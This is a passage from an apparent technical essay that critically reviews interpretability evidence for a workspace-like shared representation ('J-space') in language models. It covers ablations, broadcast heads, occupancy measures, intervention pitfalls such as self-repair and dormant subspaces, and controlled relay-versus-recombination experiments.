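This is plausible. Suppose a problem requires the model to compute 42 and then add 7. If it answers directly, 42 is an unstated intermediate result, which the ablation can remove. If it first writes "42", the number re-enters the network as input, below the ablated layers. Writing out each step also leaves the model less to work out before its next output.

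Part of the protection comes from the ablation procedure. Just before the model writes "42", that token is probably among its ten most likely outputs, so the ablation spares it. When the model answers directly, 42 is much less likely to be in the top ten, so it usually isn't spared. The experiment therefore removes unstated results more thoroughly than results the model is about to write. But writing out a solution takes many more forward passes, and the ablation disturbs each one, so there are more chances for an error.

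The score could be higher because the step the model is about to write becomes easier to compute, or because a result it has already written becomes easier to use. Giving the ablated model all the correct steps except the last would isolate the second effect. If it could then add 7 to a written 42 but could not get to 42 by itself, the written text would be replacing the J-space as a place to store results, but not the computation that produces them.

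### Flexible and automatic tasks

Gurnee and colleagues explain the whole pattern by distinguishing flexible from automatic processing. A model needs the J-space to pass an intermediate result to an arbitrary operation specified by the context, such as naming an author from a language. It doesn't need the J-space for routine operations, such as writing the next Spanish word. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, regard the selective effects of the swap and the ablation as consistent with global workspace theory.

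TriviaQA fits this distinction badly. Ablation pushed its score well below Haiku's, even though Gurnee and colleagues give one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things the model does without the J-space. Some trivia questions combine several clues, so they may involve more than one step. An easy check would be to sort the questions by number of steps and see whether ablation lowers scores on those with only one.

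The reuse test gives a second reason to doubt that simple recall is automatic. A question about a country's capital requires only one fact, but swapping the country in the J-space usually changed the answer. The model evidently used the J-space for at least some one-step questions, though it might have been able to answer them without it.

Nanda's account of factual recall suggests why. In his Michael Jordan example, a model that retrieves "basketball" early could use it later to name the player's sport or to predict that an article will mention a stadium. Nanda argues that a concept with many uses should have one consistent direction that many components can read, while a concept that only one component reads may not use a shared direction. On this view, even a simple fact can pass through the shared format. The ablation could also remove "basketball" early, because it is unlikely to be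 the next word after "Jordan" and so is not exempt there.

This account also fits line length, which the model normally uses for little besides line breaks. It fits the language of a passage less well, because language affects almost every word the model writes, yet doesn't seem to need the J-space to do so. The number of possible uses therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless choosing the next word counts as a single use.

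Continuing a text can also depend on the J-space. In ordinary documents, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablation changed some predictions that relied on something the model had inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a quoted speech. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but more generically. These selected examples don't show how common such predictions are, but they suggest that "text continuation" is too broad a category, since the need for the J-space may vary from word to word.

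The effect of removing a concept also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. On 63 items where the intact model did both tasks reliably, they removed the direction for the implied concept, in this case "France". Removing it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming, but the model gave the implied answer about five times as often when told to avoid it. Removing it in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. An equally large change to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect on avoidance, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result.

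The model could still name the country without the early J-space copy of "France", perhaps because later layers inferred it again from the clues. This was possible even though naming the country requires both an inference and an explicit report, which should make it a flexible task. Dependence on the J-space can therefore vary with depth, even for one concept in one sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. That would make the term precise, but it would also make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. For the claim to be an empirical finding, researchers would need another way to identify automatic tasks.

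Practice is the obvious candidate for explaining which tasks survive ablation of the J-space, since global workspace theory treats well-practised operations as automatic. Translation fits this explanation poorly, because a large language model has presumably had a lot of practice at it, yet ablation still seriously impairs it. A more direct test would be to train a model on thousands of Caesar-cipher messages and repeat the ablation at intervals. If practice moves a task out of the J-space, the ablation should do less harm as training continues, even after the intact model's accuracy has stopped rising.

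## How much do shared representations hold, and how many components use them?

Removing ten directions per token position was enough to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. This would make sense if the J-space held only a few concepts at a time and many components relied on them. Global workspace theory predicts both. A capacity bottleneck requires a limit on how many concepts the J-space can hold, while its use by many components supports the claim that it provides a common format.

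### Twenty-five directions, fewer ideas

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the J-space's occupancy, meaning the number of lens vectors that are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with $K$ lens vectors and then raise $K$. Each extra vector reduces the error, but so would an extra random direction, because some member of any large set will fit slightly. They therefore repeat the procedure with an equally large set of random directions, and take as the occupancy the value of $K$ at which

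$$E(K-1) - E(K) < E_{\text{rand}}(K-1) - E_{\text{rand}}(K).$$

$E(K)$ is the error remaining after $K$ lens vectors, and $E_{\text{rand}}(K)$ is the error remaining after $K$ random directions. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the network. In the middle layers its median is about 25, though it varies with the text.

These 25 directions can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens readings already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The model may have been representing one idea that no single token names exactly, so several lens vectors together came closest to it.

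The share of variance is just as hard to interpret. With $K$ set to the median occupancy, the lens vectors never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. But variance measures how long a component of the activation is, and a short component can still distinguish many concepts if later layers amplify it. A free choice of 25 vectors from a vocabulary of 100,000 would carry

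$$\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{25} \approx 330 \text{ bits},$$

even without counting the weights, compared with about 17 bits for a written token. The real figure must be much lower because related words tend to appear together. Still, a J-space with only 25 active directions could in principle pass on far more than a single written word.

Most of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to learn a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations. After excluding features that mainly promote the next token, they found that at most about 15% of features gave a sharply peaked lens reading. The features with diffuse readings included one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

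### Lists of 80 words

To count concepts more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 lens tokens in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma. This number stayed flat as the list went on because older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at a single layer 79% of the way up the network, so the model can evidently represent different words in different layers at the same position.

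When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them counted as present after the first few, including words the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was focusing on the category and representing it through the words that belong to it. But a single direction for "animal" in the activation could produce much the same result, because every animal whose lens vector overlaps with that direction would move up the ranking, just as "Tokyo" scored well in the earlier two-dimensional example. The count also combines words from different layers, since only 25 words can be in the top 25 at any one layer.

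New categories displaced old ones quickly. When eight colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readings once the model had read the first colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, individual words stayed in the readings long after the model had read them, so a change of category, rather than the number of tokens since, seems to clear them.

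Six unrelated words may not be the J-space's maximum, since the task didn't require the model to keep them there. If the model later needed the third word, an attention head could fetch it from that word's own position. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the model with people, whose working memory has no such lossless record of the past. The J-space might hold more words if a question required the model to combine them at one position.

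### Two silent tasks at once

Another experiment placed more demand on the J-space. The model copied an unrelated sentence while under instructions to concentrate on two other things. In one version, these were citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, they were citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens where one item was among the top ten lens tokens and measured how often the other was too. They compared this with how often the other item appeared at those tokens when the model had only one thing to concentrate on.

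| What the model had in mind | Both present at a token | Expected from the single-task prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but the concept and the answer to the sum rarely did. In one example, the concept, citrus fruits, appeared at the "ook" in "crookedly", and the answer, seven, appeared at the next word, "on".

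The answer also appeared less often overall. It reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95% of trials when the model only had to do the sum, and on 72% when it also had to think about a concept. That decline could explain part of the 9%, but probably not all of it, since reducing 29% in the same proportion gives about 22%. This estimate is rough because one figure is a share of tokens and the other is a share of trials.

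Of the study's results, this one comes closest to showing that the J-space runs out of room. But the model never had to output "seven", so the 72% is how often the answer was readable, not how often the model got the sum right. The model may also have skipped the sum on some trials because it was told to do two things, for reasons unrelated to room in the J-space. If the J-space had a fixed number of slots, a second concept should have interfered with the first, but it barely did. The model seems to have difficulty calculating while something else is present, and a calculation may need layers and attention heads as well as room.

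The model could also avoid the conflict by using different tokens for the two tasks. Greenblatt's filler numbers, which raised scores on two-hop questions, may have helped for a similar reason, though extra tokens also allow more computation of other kinds.

None of these experiments tests whether limited capacity causes reasoning errors, because none varies the number of unrelated intermediate results that a question needs. Formal bounds on a transformer's width don't settle this either, because they apply to the whole residual stream, not just this small part of it.

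### How strongly the next layer responds

The evidence that many components use the J-space comes mostly from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues took a direction $v$ of length one at layer $\ell$, fed it by itself into the MLP block of the next layer, and compared the size of the output with the typical output for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_u\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u) \rVert}$$

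A gain of 1 means that the block responds to $v$ as strongly as to a random direction. The gain for lens vectors is about 1 in the early layers, rises to roughly 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the top. The gain for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to stays near 1 in every layer.

Gurnee and colleagues call the measure approximate because a real activation contains many directions at once, and an MLP block may respond differently to one direction when others are present. Comparing lens vectors with random directions also favours the lens vectors. They come from derivatives of the model's output, so one would expect later layers to respond to them more.

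Gain also measures how strongly components respond, not how many respond, so a few neurons that react very strongly could produce a gain of 10. A separate analysis is more relevant to how many components read the J-space. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction that best matched its input weights, choosing from lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions from adjacent layers. The best match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle layers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many neurons in the middle layers therefore seem tuned to read lens vectors, although more than a third match a neuron direction better.

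Gurnee and colleagues repeated both measurements with sparse autoencoder features, sorted by how sharply each feature's lens reading peaked on a few tokens. The sharpest 1% had the highest gain, while the gain of the bottom half stayed near 1. In the first of the middle layers, the sharpest features had a higher gain than the lens vectors. They take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the model's shared representation. If so, their route test, which held only lens vectors fixed, may have left some of the shared representation free to change.

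The features also show where neurons read from the J-space and where they write to it. Gurnee and colleagues divided the features into six equal groups by sharpness, so each group would match 17% of neurons by chance. Soon after the start of the middle layers, the sharpest group best matched the input weights of up to 42% of neurons, and the least sharp group 6%. For output weights, the sharpest group's share peaked much later, towards the top of the network.

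This order fits multi-step reasoning a little awkwardly, since one component has to write an intermediate result before another can read it. Few layers remain to use a result written near the top. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the late writing prepares the output. Some of the J-space's many connections may therefore help the model output a word and do little to pass results to the next step.

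### Attention heads that copy the contents

An intermediate result found at "Fuji" can reach a later word only through an attention head. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in moving J-space content. A head's value and output weights combine into one matrix, $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. They gave each head two scores. The first is the average size of $W_{OV}v$ over the lens vectors, relative to random directions. The second measures whether the head preserves the identity of what it copies. If the input is the lens vector for "Japan" and the output is closer to that vector than to any other lens vector, the head scores 1 for it. If "Japan" is the second closest, the head scores ½. They compare this second score with the head's score on random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

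They called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers, ranked by the worse of each head's two results, broadcast heads. Any set of vectors will have some heads that copy it best, so they needed to know whether the lens vectors were unusual. They therefore rotated the whole set by a random rotation $R$ and looked for the heads that best copied the rotated vectors. A rotation changes where the vectors point but keeps all the lengths and angles between them:

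$$(Rv_i)\cdot(Rv_j) = v_i \cdot v_j$$

The best heads for the rotated set scored far lower on both measures, so the high scores depend on these particular directions and not just on the set's geometry. This control is weak, since a random rotation probably turns the vectors away from the directions the model uses. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features are a stricter comparison because they come from the model's real activations. Features with intermediate lens sharpness also had much weaker copying heads than the lens vectors did.

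To see what the broadcast heads do, Gurnee and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Without the broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
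| Rate of reporting an injected concept (54% in the intact model) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |
| Fall in language about experience, relative to removing the J-space's strongest contents | About a third | Almost none |

The injected-concept test gives the clearest result. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a thought might have been implanted in it, added a lens vector such as "lightning" to its activations throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. To answer, the model had to carry "lightning" from the message to its reply, and it seldom did so without the broadcast heads. Removing as many random heads from the same layers did not cause the same failure, so the failure is not a general effect of losing that many heads.

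The study reports no test of multi-step reasoning with these heads removed. To report "lightning", the model only has to relay the concept, not combine it with a stored fact. If removing the heads lowered two-hop accuracy, that would be evidence that they deliver intermediate results to the components that use them. If accuracy held up, the model might be doing both steps at one position, where no head needs to carry the intermediate result, or other heads might be carrying it. Other sources are plausible because two-thirds of the top lens tokens remain even at the most affected layers.

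The particular heads may not matter much beyond one trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares separately trained copies of the same model and finds that individual heads vary noticeably between copies, especially at middle depths, while the residual stream is more stable. The shared format may therefore be more likely than the heads to recur across different models.

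### Where the middle layers begin

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace-like part of the network between about 38% and 92% of its depth. Near the lower boundary, lens readings become sharply peaked, and the top token begins to persist from one position to the next, as one would expect if it represented a topic rather than a single word. Near the upper boundary, the readings become predictions of the next token. Similarities among the lens vectors also divide the layers into three blocks, with boundaries at about the same depths.

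All of these statistics come from the lens, so a change in how well the lens works could produce them. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. According to axrlab's newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that Anthropic's own code shows no clear three-part division in open-weight models. This report is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume that every model has such a band.

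The experiment with blended countries is better evidence for the lower boundary, because its main measurement doesn't use the lens. It covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. If $\alpha$ is the share of country A in a blend of A and B, the measurement at each layer is how far the resulting activation $h_\alpha$ has moved from the activation for country B towards the one for country A:

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2}$$

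If the layers passed the mixture on unchanged, $p$ would equal $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ would have to rise by 0.8 to take $p$ from 10% to 90%. The required rise shrinks steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the model starts to favour one country well before layer 38 and does not switch in a single step.

An average $p$ of 0.5 could mean that $p$ is near 0.5 in every run, or that half the runs represent one country and half represent the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at individual runs with the most ambiguous mixtures. In early layers, $p$ was near 0.5 in most runs. About halfway up the network, it was usually near 0 or 1 for the J-space part of the activation, but still intermediate for the rest in many runs. A little higher, it was near 0 or 1 for the rest too, so the shift to a single reading is not unique to the J-space part, although it happens somewhat earlier there.

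Each sentence had a single gap, and a blended word there should stand for one place, so this test doesn't show that the J-space can hold only one country. When prompted for two separate concepts, the model could represent both at the same token.

### Evidence from other models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar switching in open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", and blended the activations at the last token after the first layer. As the blend shifted from one prompt to the other, the model's output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the two prompts had similar meanings, the output changed smoothly. The jumps were sharper in larger models and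 grew sharper during training, while untrained models showed almost none.

This result is weaker evidence about middle-layer representations than Gurnee and colleagues' citation of it suggests. Janiak and colleagues altered the activation near the bottom of the network and measured the result at the top, so the jump could arise anywhere in between. When they made the change after layer 7 of a 28-layer model, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump, so some of the sharpening seems to happen in the first seven layers and some higher up. They also report similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

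Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied the middle layers without a lens. They distinguished redundant information, which each of two sources provides by itself, from synergistic information, which only the two together provide. For example, whether two coin tosses match is synergistic information, because neither toss alone indicates it. They recorded how the size of each attention head's output varied over 100 generated tokens, then estimated how much of each kind of information every pair of heads carried. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern among its experts, which are alternative MLP blocks.

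In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so it does not come from the architecture alone. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that training produces a workspace-like distinction because it is useful for flexible planning. The gradual emergence is consistent with this, though none of these measurements tests planning.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to redundant heads reduced it least. When they trained only half of the heads of a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half improved accuracy more than training a random half or the redundant half. The choice of half made no difference with ordinary supervised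 training.

These results support the idea that middle layers combine information in a way that matters for hard problems. They provide much less support for a shared representation, because the method uses the size of each head's output but not its direction. Two heads could be highly synergistic even if they write to separate parts of the residual stream and no single component reads both. The extra harm may also be due to depth, because the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers while the random heads came from the whole model. A comparison with less synergistic heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

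## What would show that reasoning has to pass through them?

Many components in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond strongly to J-space directions, and changing a concept there often changes the answer. Both could be true even if the model could reason without the J-space. The claim that reasoning has to pass through a shared representation means that no other route would work, so an experiment supports the claim only if it would have detected another route if one existed.

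Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what each kind of evidence can support. A detector that finds "Japan" in an activation supports only the claim that the activation is associated with Japan. An ablation that stops the model from answering "Tokyo" shows what that ablation does on the prompts tested, but not that the removed part was the only one that did this computation. Claims about a single case are even harder to support, because a researcher can rerun one question with an edit but needs independent evidence that the edit changed only the country. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to measure and to list the other explanations that would produce the same measurements. Several of those explanations come from the interventions themselves.

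### Compensation for a removed part

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to change its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would therefore encourage such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later components do with it. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the final score and the change in the direct effect:

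$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If a researcher ablates the head by replacing its output with one from an unrelated text, the score should fall by about 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this effect, called self-repair, for many heads in later layers across several families of models. Self-repair was usually incomplete, though sometimes the score rose after the ablation. For a single head, it varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work.

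Some of this compensation needs no second route. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the size of the vector. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

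If the original score is 10 and the factor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, a direct loss of 0.5 becomes a loss of 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, setting the output to zero triggered self-repair on every token they counted, and substituting an output from another text triggered it on 91%.

Only one of the two kinds of compensation counts against a bottleneck. If a later layer works out "Japan" again after an ablation, the model has another way to reach the answer, which counts against the route claim. If the remaining scores merely grow, no information has taken another route. An experimenter can tell the two apart by holding the scaling factor at its original value. Freezing all the later components as well would show what the removed part normally contributes, but not whether the model could manage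 without it.

### States that no text would produce

An edited activation may be one that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose that every natural activation of some kind lies within a distance $r$ of a centre point, in two dimensions. With coordinates measured from the centre, combining the horizontal coordinate of the natural state $(r, 0)$ with the vertical coordinate of the natural state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is about $1.4r$ from the centre, which is outside the natural range even though both coordinates came from natural states.

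The test for a route bottleneck necessarily has this problem, because it combines a shared representation that indicates Japan with a remainder that indicates Italy, and hardly any ordinary text would produce that combination.

Whether this matters depends on how later layers respond. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an activation $h$ with four coordinates feeds three units, and a positive total means that the network outputs "A" instead of "B":

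$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only $u_2$. The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and the output changes to A, as predicted. But the only active unit is $u_3$, which no natural state activates, so the edit worked through a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

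Gurnee and colleagues used a difference of averages in the same way to change 21 to another value in the middle of a sum. Their edits worked only in the layers where the lens had already shown the number. There is no particular reason for a spurious pathway to match those layers, so it seems an unlikely explanation for their result. It is harder to dismiss when an edit works without matching the lens in this way.

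One remedy is to move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural states. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect was spurious. But that point is also the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so moving an edit there could also erase a genuine effect.

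Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far edits move activations from their natural range and repeating each edit in several contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit looks harmless until a separate context value passes 0.75, when the output jumps to a third class. Without the edit, no context value below 1 causes this jump. Researchers can also penalise unnatural states while searching for the directions to edit. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty made the edited states more natural without making the edits less successful, though they warn that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

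### A patch that activates a dormant direction

Swaps and most of the transplants discussed so far alter only a few directions in the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such edits can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use.

Take an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between countries, but no later component reads it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on all these questions. Japan is then (1, 0) and Italy is (−1, 0). Now take the direction halfway between the two axes, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and replace Italy's component along $v$ with Japan's. The components are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$:

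$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the answer may change from "Rome" to "Tokyo". One half of $v$ encodes the country but nothing later in the model uses it, while the other half can change the answer but the model never uses it on its own. A researcher who saw the answer change would wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the country in the model's reasoning.

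Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the MLP blocks of real language models. An automated search is likely to find them because it selects for any direction that changes the output. The researchers argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem. Many directions in an MLP block's hidden layer are lost when the block's output is added to the stream, so the hidden layer can hold a lot of information that doesn't affect later layers.

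The Jacobian lens gives some further protection because a direction that no later component reads has a derivative of zero, so it contributes nothing to a lens vector. Probes made by averaging activations, which Gurnee and colleagues used to split an intermediate into two parts, lack this protection. A direct check is to split the edited direction into the part that later components can read and the part they can't, then edit only the readable part. The answer should still change, and activations should vary along that part on ordinary questions.

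### Choices of method, and networks that have learned nothing

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) studied how the conclusions researchers draw from activation patching depend on how they corrupt the input, how they measure the output and what range of layers they patch.

In He and Wu's models with a second connection between modules, zeroing the workspace barely reduced accuracy, but replacing its contents with those from another input reduced the two models' correct answers by 96 and 84 out of 512. This is probably because training had zeroed the workspace on half of the examples, so the models had learned to handle an empty workspace but not one with the wrong contents. Nobody trained Claude to work without its J-space, so ablating it could just as well overstate the J-space's importance by doing more harm than the missing information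 explains.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a cruder failure in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple detector trained on its activations still predicted with some success whether a review was positive. They also cite researchers who obtained plausible explanations from random networks using causal methods.

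One recommended control is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised versions of the same network. Twenty versions are enough for a conventional significance test, because the probability of a result beating all of them by chance would be at most 1/21. For swaps, a fully random network is too easy a comparison, since it can't answer two-hop questions and no edit would make it answer "Rome" reliably. A more informative control would keep the trained network and make edits of the same size along random directions.

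### Relaying and recombining

Even an intervention with none of these faults may not show what the shared representation carries. In an example from He and Wu, one module of a network stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?", but fails when the experimenter cuts the connection between the modules.

The module with the holders could have sent "Jeff", and the other module could have looked up Jeff's location, which would be recombination. But if the first module had some way to work out the location, it could have sent "room" instead, and the other module would only have had to pass it on, which would be relaying. The ablation has the same result in both cases.

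So does an ordinary transplant. Suppose the experimenter takes a message from an input that differs only in who holds the football. If Bill holds it there, and Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, then a relayed answer and a recombined answer are both "hospital". He and Wu therefore choose a donor input that differs in both kinds of fact:

| Input | Holder of the football | Relevant locations | Correct answer |
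|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, in which the network runs | Jeff | Jeff in the room, Bill in the hospital | Room |
| Donor, from which the message comes | Bill | Bill in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| Donor's holder with recipient's locations | Bill | Bill in the hospital | Hospital |

If the answer after the transplant is "room", the receiver did not use the transplanted representation. If it is "kitchen", the receiver gave the donor's answer. If it is "hospital", the receiver combined the donor's holder with the locations in its own input. "Hospital" is not the correct answer for either input, so the network is very unlikely to have copied it from one of them.

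To check that the test works, He and Wu trained four small networks whose design fixes where the computation happens. The two relaying networks gave the donor's answer in all 2,048 of their cases, and the two recombining networks gave the combined answer in all 2,048 of theirs.

### A network with only one route

He and Wu then applied the test to AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model they designed so they could list every route through it. Of its four modules, one can read only the records of holders, another can read only the records of locations, and two can read no records. Each token of the answer takes four rounds of computation. In each round, every module writes a message, the model weights the messages against one another, and every module receives the weighted mixture in the next round. The part that outputs words reads the answering module's state but not the mixture.

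Training rewarded only correct answers and did not specify what the modules should send. Four separately trained copies answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly.

**Is the channel needed?** When the channel is off, the answering module receives only zeros from the others. Its state after the first round depends on the question and its own records, its state after the second round depends on the same things, and so on up to the answer. The answer is therefore a fixed function of those two inputs,

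$$\text{answer} = F(\text{question},\ \text{receiver's records}),$$

and this puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose three test inputs share the question and all the locations, but Jeff holds the football in two of them and Bill in the third. The network must give the same answer to all three, so it can get at most two right. Adding this up over every group $g$ of inputs that look the same to the receiver gives

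$$\text{accuracy with the channel off} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\max_a\, n_g(a),$$

where $n$ is the number of test inputs and $n_g(a)$ is the number in group $g$ whose correct answer is $a$. No ablation of a pretrained transformer comes with such a guarantee, because other routes stay open.

AFGW's accuracy on two-step questions fell from 98% to between 21% and 27% when the channel was off. The best possible guesser with access to the receiver's records would score 46–53%, so the models depend on the channel even more than their design requires. Accuracy on one-step questions, which need only one module's records, fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, so general damage can't explain the larger fall.

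When He and Wu transplanted one message from the donor input, at the last round whose messages the modules still read, the models gave the combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. With the transplant, they gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing, and neither did transplanting a message from the final round, which no module reads.

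A module selects a record by comparing it with a query, a vector that depends partly on the broadcast. If the transplanted message works by making the receiver look up Bill instead of Jeff, the change in the receiver's queries should account for the whole effect. To test this, He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored the original queries, and also kept the original message but installed the queries that the transplant had produced. The table gives the share of combined answers.

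| | Original queries | Queries produced by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted message | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Restoring the old queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing the new queries reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047. Both tests are needed because, if the answer changed only when the new message and the new queries were both present, restoring the old queries would still undo the effect, but installing the new ones would do nothing. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved at least 93% of the effect. When the queries came from a donor in which a third person, Cara, held the object, the models gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases.

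In a separate version of the network, three receivers could use the same message. One module had the holders, and the three receivers had people's locations, colours and access rights. In 84% of 1,024 cases, a single transplanted message led all three to give the answers expected from combining it with their own information, compared with 3% before. The reuse test looked for this kind of common format in Claude, but here the correct answer differs by receiver, so a relayed answer would have been visible. In none of the 1,024 cases did the receivers copy the donor's three answers.

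### Models that look alike under ablation

AFGW's design does not force it to recombine. He and Wu trained two more models in which the sending module could read both kinds of record. They scrambled the receiver's location records throughout one model's training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models had intact records at test time.

| Test | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
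|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 512 | 511 | 512 |
| Correct answers with the channel off | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary transplant, on another 512 questions | Donor's answer in 512 | Donor's answer in 512 |
| Three-answer transplant | Donor's answer in 511 | Combined answer in 512 |
| Queries account for the change | In 0 of 511 changed cases | In 512 of 512 changed cases |

Both models need the channel and follow an ordinary transplant every time, but one uses the channel for an intermediate result and the other for a finished answer. When He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records on only a quarter of the training examples, four further models relayed on 84% to 100% of questions. Without scrambling, models that could have relayed recombined instead.

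Ordinary transplants between two-hop questions about real facts have the same weakness. Both runs use the same weights, which store the fact that Rome is Italy's capital, so the relayed and recombined answers are both "Rome". Gurnee and colleagues had to rely on other evidence, such as the finding that swaps of the intermediate and swaps of the answer took effect at different depths.

### Use without need, and need without use

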